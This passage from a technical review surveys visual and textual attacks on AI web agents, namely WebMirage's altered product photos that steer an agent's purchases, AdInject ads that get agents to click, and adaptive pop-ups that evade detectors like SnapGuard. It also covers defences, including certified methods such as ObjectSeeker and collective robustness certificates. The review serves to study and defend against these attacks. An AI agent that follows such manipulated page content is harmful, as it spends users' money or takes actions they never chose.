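A real advertiser could control this region of the screenshot, but wouldn't have the exact screenshot or the user's request, and the search starts from both. The search also takes about an hour. Dai and colleagues report that performance drops when the agent uses a different screen resolution.

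In one example, the user wants to add a television series to a watchlist, but the agent clicks a button inside the attacker's ad instead. This counts as a successful attack, but because the button is part of the ad, the click gives little evidence that the ad changed how the model read anything else.

### A photo with changing neighbours

A seller in an online shop doesn't know which products will appear next to theirs, or in what order. This defeats an attack that aims for a fixed reply. Suppose a seller's guitar is labeled B, and the seller adds a pattern to its photo that makes the model answer "B". The shop then reorders its products, so the seller's guitar becomes D and a competitor's becomes B. If the pattern still works, the agent buys the competitor's guitar. With four equally likely positions, even a perfect attack of this kind would sell the right guitar only a quarter of the time.

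WebMirage recomputes the label at every step of the search. The program puts the altered photo in a random position k, fills the other positions with random photos z of similar things, and rebuilds the list of elements. It then looks for

δ* = argmin over δ of the average, over k and z, of L( f( S(δ, k, z), C_k ), label_k ),

where δ is the change to the photo (at most 16/255 per pixel), S is the resulting screenshot, C_k is the new list and label_k is the label that the photo has in it. A pattern that triggers one fixed letter can't do well on this average. The photo has to make the model choose whichever label belongs to it.

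Han and colleagues also analysed the agents' code to find out which parts of a reply reach the browser. Most of the reply is reasoning that the program throws away, so they limited the loss to the tokens that determine the action. This shortened the target from 88 tokens to 9.5 on average.

They tested two agents on 13 public websites and two versions of a third agent in a sandbox, using six open models in all. On the public sites, they replaced the photo only in their own browser, so no real shopper saw the replacement. They kept only the 2,250 tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack and in which it chose an item other than the attacker's, so every successful attack changed the agent's decision. An attack counted as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item.

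On average, WebMirage succeeded 91.9% of the time. Han and colleagues re-ran three earlier attacks on the same tasks, and the strongest, Chameleon, reached 17.4%. Chameleon also varies the surroundings during its search, but it aims for the same reply each time, including the label. VWA-Adv uses a single screenshot and tries to change the text that a model writes about an image before the model chooses an action. EIA adds written instructions to the page and was originally an attack on form-filling. Two of the three earlier attacks were therefore tested on a task they were not built for.

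A version of WebMirage that targeted the whole reply, but still used the correct label for each page, succeeded 70.4% of the time. Most of WebMirage's lead over Chameleon must therefore come from something other than the choice of tokens, most likely the changing labels.

The 91.9% comes from page arrangements that WebMirage had used in its search, but a seller needs the photo to work on new arrangements. The table's SeeAct results are averages over five models.

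| Type of site | WebMirage, known arrangement | WebMirage, new arrangement | Chameleon, known | Chameleon, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 93.8% | 91.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Accommodation | 94.4% | 91.0% | 18.6% | 9.0% |
| Tutoring | 91.2% | 87.6% | 18.4% | 8.2% |
| Home services | 74.0% | 67.8% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

The altered photo works almost as well beside photos it has never appeared with. Its size affects success more. On test pages with four photos, success averaged 62.8% when the altered photo covered 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. This may help explain the lower success rates for home services, where photos are often small.

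When the attacker's photo was visible but irrelevant to the user's request, the agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. WebMirage therefore seems to work mainly by swaying the choice between suitable items, a narrower effect than that of the malicious image patches. On public sites, SeeAct clicked the attacker's item in 90.0% of the tasks and went on to complete the purchase or booking in 86.9%.

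How success is defined can greatly change the result in other studies too. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of visual patches on computer-use agents from the model's output to the real environment. The success rates on their three measures were 84.5%, 47.0% and, for the end-to-end attack, 20.3%.

### Ads that persuade in words

An advertiser may be able to mislead an agent with readable text, without altering pixels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdInject*, assume an advertiser who knows neither the agent's model nor the user's request, and who can supply only text, an image and a link. Their ads present clicking as necessary for the agent to continue its task. They tested these ads on two standard sets of agent tasks, VisualWebArena and OSWorld. The ranges below cover different forms of input, such as a screenshot alone or a screenshot with a text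 version of the page.

| Model | Clicked the ad, VisualWebArena | Clicked the ad, OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73–94% | 78–96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38–67% | 36–67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31–67% | 41–84% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Not tested | 22–24% |

Click rates depended on the wording. GPT-4o clicked a false virus warning in 21% of its tasks and Claude 3.7 in 1%, but neither ever clicked an ordinary coffee ad in the same slot.

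In one test, GPT-4o received only the text version of the page and still clicked these ads in 73% of tasks, so the attack doesn't exploit the way a network combines pixels. A smaller receptive field or weaker attention between distant tiles would therefore not fix the problem. However, a person can read the ad and recognize its purpose, which isn't true of a faint change to a photo.

The ad's size mattered here as well. When the agent used a screenshot with numbered elements, GPT-4o clicked an ad covering 4% of the screen in 38% of tasks and one covering 8% in 94%. Enlarging the ad to 12% made almost no further difference.

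A click is also a weaker outcome than a purchase or a command. Agents often went back and finished the original task, and in most tests they completed about as many tasks with the ad as without it. The harm from a click depends on the page the ad links to, which the experiment didn't include.

### Models with secret weights

The pixel attacks all need gradients, and the companies behind the best-known models keep the weights secret. An attacker could compute an image on an open model and try it on a closed one, but so far this has rarely worked.

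Wang, Bloch and colleagues didn't test WebInject on closed models. Aichberger and colleagues computed one image for three versions of Llama 3.2 at once: the smaller model with and without instruction training, and the larger model with it. The image worked more than 90% of the time on each, but failed on the fourth combination, the larger model without instruction training.

MIRAGE images computed on LLaVA produced the attacker's intended action in 8.4% of tasks on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A plain written instruction in the same region succeeded in 13.5% of tasks on GPT-5.4, so the hour of optimisation gave the attacker no advantage on that model.

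WebMirage's photos worked 81% to 94% of the time on relatives of the model they were computed on, such as an earlier release, but only 4.5% to 24% of the time on unrelated models. Keeping the weights secret may therefore protect a company less if it has built its model on an open one. The failure on the fourth Llama model seems to contradict the high success rate on related models, but that attack needed an exact command of 33 tokens, while WebMirage needs little more than a label and a click.

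Readable attacks transfer more easily. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote deceptive pop-ups for an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B. The pop-ups that succeeded against it also worked, unchanged, 84% to 95% of the time on agents based on two other open models.

These numbers may not hold for a new model. The agents in *AdInject* used models from 2024 and 2025, and most of the pixel attacks targeted small open models. A stronger model may ignore a crude message, or it may read a small one that older models missed, so each new model needs its own test.

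### Detecting attacks in the screenshot

A detector that looks for suspicious messages can miss altered pixels. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with GPT-4o, which they asked to judge whether an image contained an attack.

| Attack | GPT-4o detects | SnapGuard detects |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups with readable text | 84% | 70% |
| Instructions in users' posts | 92% | 71% |
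| WebInject | 0% | 53% |
| VWA-Adv, altered image | 4% | 75% |
| VWA-Adv, whole screenshot | 0% | 13% |
| False alarms on harmless screenshots | 0% | 14% |

SnapGuard combines two checks. One extracts the text from the screenshot, including faint text, and searches it for requests to click, sign in or ignore instructions. The other measures how much the image varies. If g is the size of the change in brightness at a pixel, the check computes

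φ = average of g² − (average of g)²

over the whole screenshot, and raises an alarm if φ is below 4,450. Du and colleagues observed that malicious screenshots tended to be unusually smooth.

SnapGuard takes 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o, and needs no graphics processor. Its false alarms are more of a problem, because an agent takes a screenshot at every step. If each screenshot had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, 78% of ten-step tasks would have at least one. Screenshots within a task resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower. Du and colleagues measured only detection, so it isn't clear how many ordinary tasks an agent would fail to finish with SnapGuard running.

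Smoothness is also a doubtful sign of an attack, since a plain page can be harmless. Zhang and colleagues tested SnapGuard against pop-ups that look like routine notices and hide their destination in the page's code. An attack succeeded if the agent entered text on a fake sign-in page, granted a permission or requested a file. SnapGuard reduced the success rate from 89% to 16% for agents that get a list of elements, and from 92% to 24% for agents that see only the screenshot. Nearly all its alarms came from the smoothness check. When the attacker could use SnapGuard's feedback to adjust the pop-up's wording and the page's background, with at most ten attempts per page, the success rates rose to 81% and 78%, respectively.

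Adaptive attacks defeated most of the other defences too. Averaged over all the defences, they succeeded 92% of the time against both kinds of agent. Warnings in the agent's instructions gave no protection even against the fixed pop-ups. The *AdInject* experiments had a similar result, except that a warning that named the exact button to avoid, placed next to the user's request, lowered GPT-4o's click rate from 94% to 57%.

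DeAction, which checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task, limited the adaptive attacks to a 74% success rate against agents with a list of elements. It also raised false alarms in 43 of those agents' 60 runs on harmless pages.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the WARD detector on their attack pages, and the attack's success rate fell from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other, up from 1%. They measured the zero success rate on the fixed pop-ups they had trained the detector on, so it gives little evidence about attackers who adapt.

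### Defending the choice itself

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Han and colleagues tested pixel changes, by trying several defences against WebMirage. The agent's accuracy without a defence is 100% because Han and colleagues kept only tasks that it could complete.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
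| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Search for malicious text in the page | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Comparison with separate captions of the images | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Risk check on the proposed action | 100% | 91.9% |

Only the strong noise stopped about half of the attacks, but it also made the agent fail at four in ten ordinary tasks. An attacker who included the blur or the noise in the search would probably succeed more often, as Saha and colleagues' patches did against a blurred detector.

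WebMirage can work without the features that the last three defences look for. The photo contains no text, a caption of it can be accurate, and clicking on a product is an ordinary action.

Han and colleagues also replaced the short labels with random six-character codes that changed at every step. Attack success on retail sites fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 15.9%. The models could hardly use the codes, so most of the apparent protection may come from the agent failing to click the right thing. Training a model to use such codes might restore its accuracy, but the protection might then disappear.

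Another approach is to keep the attacker's pixels away from the component that checks the agent's actions. Aichberger and colleagues propose a verifier that receives only the user's request and the next actions, without the screenshot, so no image can influence it directly. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) check the click target and the agent's stated reasoning separately and block the action if either looks risky. Both ideas should work best when the wrong action is plainly unrelated to the task, such as opening a strange website.

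They would probably do little against WebMirage. Dai and colleagues recommend that users approve critical actions themselves, which makes the agent less convenient. Even then, a user who asked for a bright, affordable guitar would be shown one that fits the description, with no sign that the agent had passed over a better one.

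## Defences that prove a distant region cannot change the answer

Tests can show that a defence fails, as they did for Saha and colleagues' blur, but a defence may pass only because the attacks were too weak.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. The limit might be one patch of a certain size, or a number of altered pixels. The proof covers attacks nobody has invented yet, and it holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the defence. A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the proof shows only that attacks within the limit can't change it.

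Two designs from earlier sections give such guarantees. PERCIVAL classifies each picture separately. Saha and colleagues' detector uses 1×1 filters, and its receptive field is too narrow for a corner patch to affect most of the image. Both designs give up information that ordinary detectors use.

Some certificates guarantee that an attack will be detected, but not that the right answer will be recovered. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that detects every harmful patched version of a certified image.

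### Hiding half the picture

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, protect an ordinary detector without retraining it. Their system works like this:

1. Draw 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image.
2. For each line, black out everything on one side and run the detector on the rest. Then do the same for the other side. This gives 120 masked copies.
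3. Run the detector on the unmasked image as well.
4. Merge all the boxes.

Suppose a patch is in the top left corner and a car is at the lower right. If a vertical line separates them, one masked copy contains the whole car and none of the patch. What the attacker prints cannot change the detector's output for that copy, no matter how wide the detector's receptive field is.

Because the patch's location is unknown, ObjectSeeker can't identify the copies that are free of it, so it collects the boxes from all of them. The attacker can add false boxes through the copies that still contain the patch, but can't stop the detector from finding the car in the others.

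The remaining danger is the merging step, because a false box might cause the program to discard a good one. The program drops a box from a masked copy only if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked image. It then groups the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and replaces each group with its union. If g is the object's true box, m a good box from a masked copy and b the box that removes it, then

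|g ∩ b| / |g| > ( 0.6 · |m| − |m outside g| ) / |g|,

where the vertical bars stand for area. Say the object covers 10,000 pixels, and m has 7,000 pixels on the object and 1,000 outside it. Any box that removes m must then cover more than (4,800 − 1,000) / 10,000, or 38%, of the object. The attacker can replace the good box only with another one that also detects the object. The union step is safe for a simpler reason, which is that a union covers at least as much of the object as each of its parts.

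### How many objects get a certificate

To certify an object in a test image, a program checks every possible position of a patch of a given size. At each position, it looks for a mask that covers the patch and still lets the detector find a good enough box. If such a mask exists for every position, no patch of that size can hide the object. Certified recall is the share of all labelled objects that pass.

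Xiang and colleagues used a square patch covering 1% of the image. They call the patch "over" if any of it lies inside the object's box, "far" if its gap to the object is more than 10% of the image's height and width, and "close" otherwise. Far and close patches lie entirely outside the box, so they are indirect attacks. YOLOR is a single-pass detector, and Swin is a two-stage detector built on a transformer.

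| Detector and dataset | Accuracy without attack, before and after | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, Pascal VOC | 94.3 → 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, Pascal VOC | 93.9 → 92.6 | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3 → 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 69.6 → 68.9 | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| YOLOR, KITTI | 93.2 → 92.9 | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

For 58.9% of the objects in Pascal VOC, no far patch of this size can make the protected YOLOR miss the object. The other objects may or may not be vulnerable. Some of them are missed even without a patch, because the researchers set the detectors to find only 80% of objects when there is no attack (60% on COCO).

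The rest of the gap probably comes from the masking. A half-hidden picture contains less context. Also, for YOLOR on Pascal VOC, a box from a masked copy counts only if its confidence is at least 0.8. With a lower threshold, the defence would certify more objects but produce more false boxes on ordinary images.

Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image barely changed the results for far and close patches, because a line that separates the patch from the object works however big the patch is. For patches over the object, certified recall fell as the patch grew. Even a 1% patch can cover many objects completely, since 47.2% of the objects in COCO take up less than 1% of the image.

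By default, ObjectSeeker guarantees only a box with the right label that overlaps the object by any amount, as in Cao and colleagues' measure for driving, so a box around the entire picture would count. This is how KITTI's 82.3% can exceed the 80% of objects found without an attack, since ordinary scoring requires a closer fit. A stricter version guarantees an overlap of at least 0.5 when the patch is far away. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of objects on Pascal VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

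The certificate also covers only attacks that hide objects. If Jerry's picture makes an ad blocker draw a false box around Tom's post, ObjectSeeker keeps the box, because its output includes everything detected in the unmasked image. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking each box with a second classifier, but that defence would have no proof.

The method also requires that a straight line can separate the patch from at least part of the object. The BBC strip lay only below the ad, so a horizontal line could have separated them. If a publisher altered the background on all four sides, no line would work, because any side of a line that contained part of the ad would also contain some of the altered background.

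Running a detector 121 times per image is slow. With 10 lines in each direction instead of 30, an image 1,280 pixels wide took 771 milliseconds on one graphics processor and 117 on eight. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels reduced this to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second, and certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, recall fell to 41.2%.

Defending against two patches is harder because the system has to try pairs of masks. On 200 images from Pascal VOC, with two patches each covering 0.5% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object, 24.6% when they were close to it and 5.1% when they were over it. They checked only a sample of the possible patch positions, so these figures are estimates.

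### Better scores without a proof

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead improved adversarial training, which had given no protection against Saha and colleagues' corner patch. During training, their method places patches at random inside the bounding boxes of about half the objects. It divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the strongest gradients. It also adds faint noise, at most 4/255 per pixel, to the whole image.

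PBCAT was compared with 12 other defences for Faster R-CNN, against attackers who knew about each defence. The table gives the average precision for detecting people. The clothing attack covers a computer-generated person in an adversarial pattern.

| Defence | No attack | Patch on the person | Adversarial clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 |
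| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 |
| AdvOD (adversarial training) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 |

The first column comes from the same photos as the patch test. NAPGuard, SAC and Jedi are designed to find and remove the patch, which hardly helps when the pattern covers the whole person.

The faint noise seems to matter more than the patches. A detector trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against the patch attack, no better than an undefended one, and adding the noise raised its score to 72.8. The noise also covers the background, so PBCAT may help against distant patches. But Li and colleagues put patches on the objects in both training and testing, so they have no direct evidence of this.

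PBCAT lowers accuracy by less than a point and, unlike ObjectSeeker, needs only one run per image. However, 77.6 is the score against one particular attack, and a better attack could lower it. Results with *higher-order* patches give reason to expect this. Researchers make these patches by training patches against a detector, training the detector to resist them, and repeating the cycle. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) reports that hardened versions of YOLOv10 recovered only part of their accuracy against the next round of patches.

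*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, which tested 11 defences using 94 patches made against 11 detectors. Its results seem at first to favour uncertified defences. With one patch per person and no defence, YOLOv3 scored 32.2. The certified defence ObjectSeeker raised this to 69.2, and DetectorGuard, an older certified defence, raised it to 68.5. NutNet and NAPGuard, which are uncertified, both reached 87.4.

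This comparison put ObjectSeeker at a disadvantage, because it is weakest when the patch is on the object. It also favoured the other defences, because the attacker made the patches without considering them. Faster R-CNN with NAPGuard scored 85.9 here, but only 47.0 when Li and colleagues tested it against an attacker who took NAPGuard into account. The attacks differed in other ways too, but knowledge of the defence probably accounts for much of the gap.

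Zheng and colleagues separately tested defences against attackers who knew about them, and many did much worse. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained effective. They attribute PAD's success to its use of a large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to compute, so its success may only mean that nobody has found the right attack yet. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image. SAC was one of the better defences in the PBCAT comparison, so its failure here is odd and suggests that the result depends on how well the researchers design the attack.

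A defence can fail on new images even if the attacker makes no attempt to evade it. Cao and colleagues found that PAD and NAPGuard worked well on the dataset used to train them but poorly on high-resolution street scenes, where PAD often missed the patch and sometimes flagged a building behind a pedestrian as a patch.

### Attacks through other nodes of a graph

ObjectSeeker certifies one object at a time. When a model has many outputs, a defender may care more about how many of them an attacker can change at once. This question is clearest for graph neural networks, because their receptive fields are easy to work out.

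A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a citation network, for example, each paper is a node, each citation is an edge, and a node's features record which words the paper contains. A graph neural network can predict each paper's subject. In each layer, a node combines its own information with its neighbours', so after two layers it has information from nodes up to two steps away. In a chain A–B–C–D, a two-layer network's prediction for A depends on A, B and C, so changing D's features cannot affect it.

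A graph is often a composite input as well. On a social network, each user edits only their own profile, but the label a model gives one user may depend on the profiles of that user's friends.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner and colleagues, 2018) presents Nettack, an attack that changes a few edges or features so that the model mislabels a chosen node. Nettack can be direct, altering the target node, or indirect, altering only other nodes, which is called an influencer attack. *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) makes the same distinction. Influencer attacks need more changes but can still work. Changing edges had more effect than changing features.

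Finkelshtein and colleagues (2020) went further and limited the attacker to a single node, which the attacker doesn't choose. The attacker changes that node's features to try to change the label of another node. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) doubt that this is realistic. Their attacker instead adds one new node to the graph, much as someone might open a fake account.

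### Counting the outputs together

An attacker who wants to change many labels has to do it with one altered graph. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2021) points out that earlier certificates calculate the worst case for each output separately, as if the attacker could submit a different graph for each one.

Suppose two outputs have receptive fields that don't overlap, each output needs at least 3 changed pixels (or node features) to flip, and the attacker may change 4. Neither output is safe when considered separately, because 4 changes are enough to flip either one. But flipping both would take at least 6, so at least one output must stay the same, although the defender can't say which because the attacker chooses.

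The guarantee is weaker when the two fields overlap. If they share 2 pixels, an attacker can change 3 pixels in each field by changing only 4 in total (the 2 shared pixels and one more in each field), so both outputs might flip.

With thousands of outputs and partly overlapping fields, Schuchardt and colleagues use an optimisation program. Let b_i be the number of changes at node i, and let p_n be the smallest number of changes for which the separate certificate of output n fails. The program finds

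max Σ t_n, with Σ over i in the field of n of b_i ≥ p_n · t_n for every n, and Σ b_i ≤ r,

where t_n is 1 if output n might flip and 0 otherwise, and r is the attacker's total budget. The number of outputs minus this maximum is the number certain to survive. The program assumes that an output flips whenever its own certificate fails, so it can overestimate the attacker but not underestimate them.

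Requiring whole numbers makes the program too slow for large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues also allow fractions. In the example with separate fields, the best fractional attack flips 4/3 outputs and leaves 2/3 unchanged. The actual number of unchanged outputs must be whole, so it is still at least 1.

On the citation graph Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes, the average certified limit rose from 7 removed features to 351. The average weights each limit by the share of nodes certified at that limit, so it doesn't mean that every label survives 351 removals. Certifying each node separately means assuming that the attacker can use the entire budget around every node at once, but 351 changes come to about one for every six nodes. The calculation took 0.29 seconds on Citeseer and over five minutes on a graph with 19,717 nodes.

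The program can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls, which is the closest match to partial control of a composite input. In one test, each of these nodes could lose at most 16 edges. Raising the total budget eventually stopped reducing the share of certified predictions, because the attacker had already made every change available at those nodes. An attacker who controls a few accounts can affect only the predictions near those accounts, even with an unlimited budget.

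This defence fails if the attacker can add edges anywhere. A new edge can connect any two nodes, so every receptive field has to include the whole graph, and counting the outputs together no longer helps. Schuchardt and colleagues consider added edges less relevant in practice, though on a social network a stranger can often add one by following someone. Attention in a transformer causes a similar problem, since the attacker's content can change how strongly distant parts affect each other.

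### When every output depends a little on everything

Many image models don't have small receptive fields. In most of the segmentation networks described earlier, each label can depend on the whole photo, although some depend mainly on nearby pixels. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) extends the collective certificate to such models.

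They build on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label appears with probability q, no change smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the answer. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.2 and q = 90%, the limit is 0.2 × 1.28, or about 0.26. The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most votes stay the same. More noise can give a larger limit, but it also makes the model less accurate.

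Localized smoothing uses different amounts of noise in different places. The program divides the image into a grid, for example 3 by 5 cells. To label the pixels in one cell, it adds little noise there and more noise to cells further away. If s_d is the noise at pixel value d, a label is safe as long as

Σ over d of (change at d / s_d)² < (Φ⁻¹(q))².

Suppose the noise is 0.15 in the label's own cell and 1.0 in the most distant one, and q is again 90%. A change confined to the label's own cell cannot alter the label unless its size exceeds 0.19. For the most distant cell, the limit is 1.28, almost seven times as large. An attacker who wants to change labels all over the image has to divide their budget among the cells, and the same kind of program as before counts how many labels stay the same.

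Schuchardt and colleagues tested segmentation with a U-Net on 100 half-size images from Pascal VOC. They made the network strictly local by cutting each image into quarters and segmenting each quarter separately. Counting the labels together then raised the average certified limit by up to 22.4 percentage points over ordinary smoothing, at the same accuracy.

When the U-Net could use the whole image, ordinary smoothing at one noise level gave an mIoU of 46.3% and an average certified limit of 0.24. Localized smoothing raised mIoU by 6.1 points and the limit to 0.25. In another setting, with noise rising from 0.15 to 1.0, separate certificates protected no labels against changes larger than 0.45. Considering the labels together raised this maximum to 1.15.

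Much of the advantage comes from extra computation, though. Each of the 15 cells needs its own 10,240 noisy copies, so one image takes 153,600 runs of the network. With the same number of copies, ordinary smoothing gave the better trade-off at most levels of accuracy. Localized smoothing stayed ahead only when mIoU was between 52.4% and 57.8% or above 60.8%. It did better on Citeseer with the same total number of copies, probably because a node's label depends more on its neighbours than a pixel's does.

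Because the program estimates q from random samples, these guarantees hold with high probability, not with certainty. Those from ObjectSeeker's masks involve no sampling.

### Limits that something enforces

All these guarantees hold only for attacks within a set limit. ObjectSeeker can run without being given the patch size, but its certificates apply only to a stated size and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues note that nobody can certify a model against an attacker with unknown or unlimited abilities. *CertMask* (2025), a paper on a newer masking defence for image classifiers, also leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

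A limit on strength gives little protection against an adversarial patch. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, so the change has a size of √3, or 1.73. In the segmentation test, no certificates remained at a size of 1.15. A change like the BBC strip would stay within that limit, because altering 2% of a 250 by 188 pixel image by 3/255 has a size of only about 0.62.

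But nothing forces a publisher to keep a strip that faint. A seller or advertiser can usually upload any picture they like, but the browser and the website enforce where it appears and how much space it takes up. A limit on area therefore describes these attackers better. Schuchardt and colleagues mention that Yatsura and colleagues proved such a guarantee for segmentation in 2022, with a limit on the patch instead of on the strength of the change, but certified each pixel separately.
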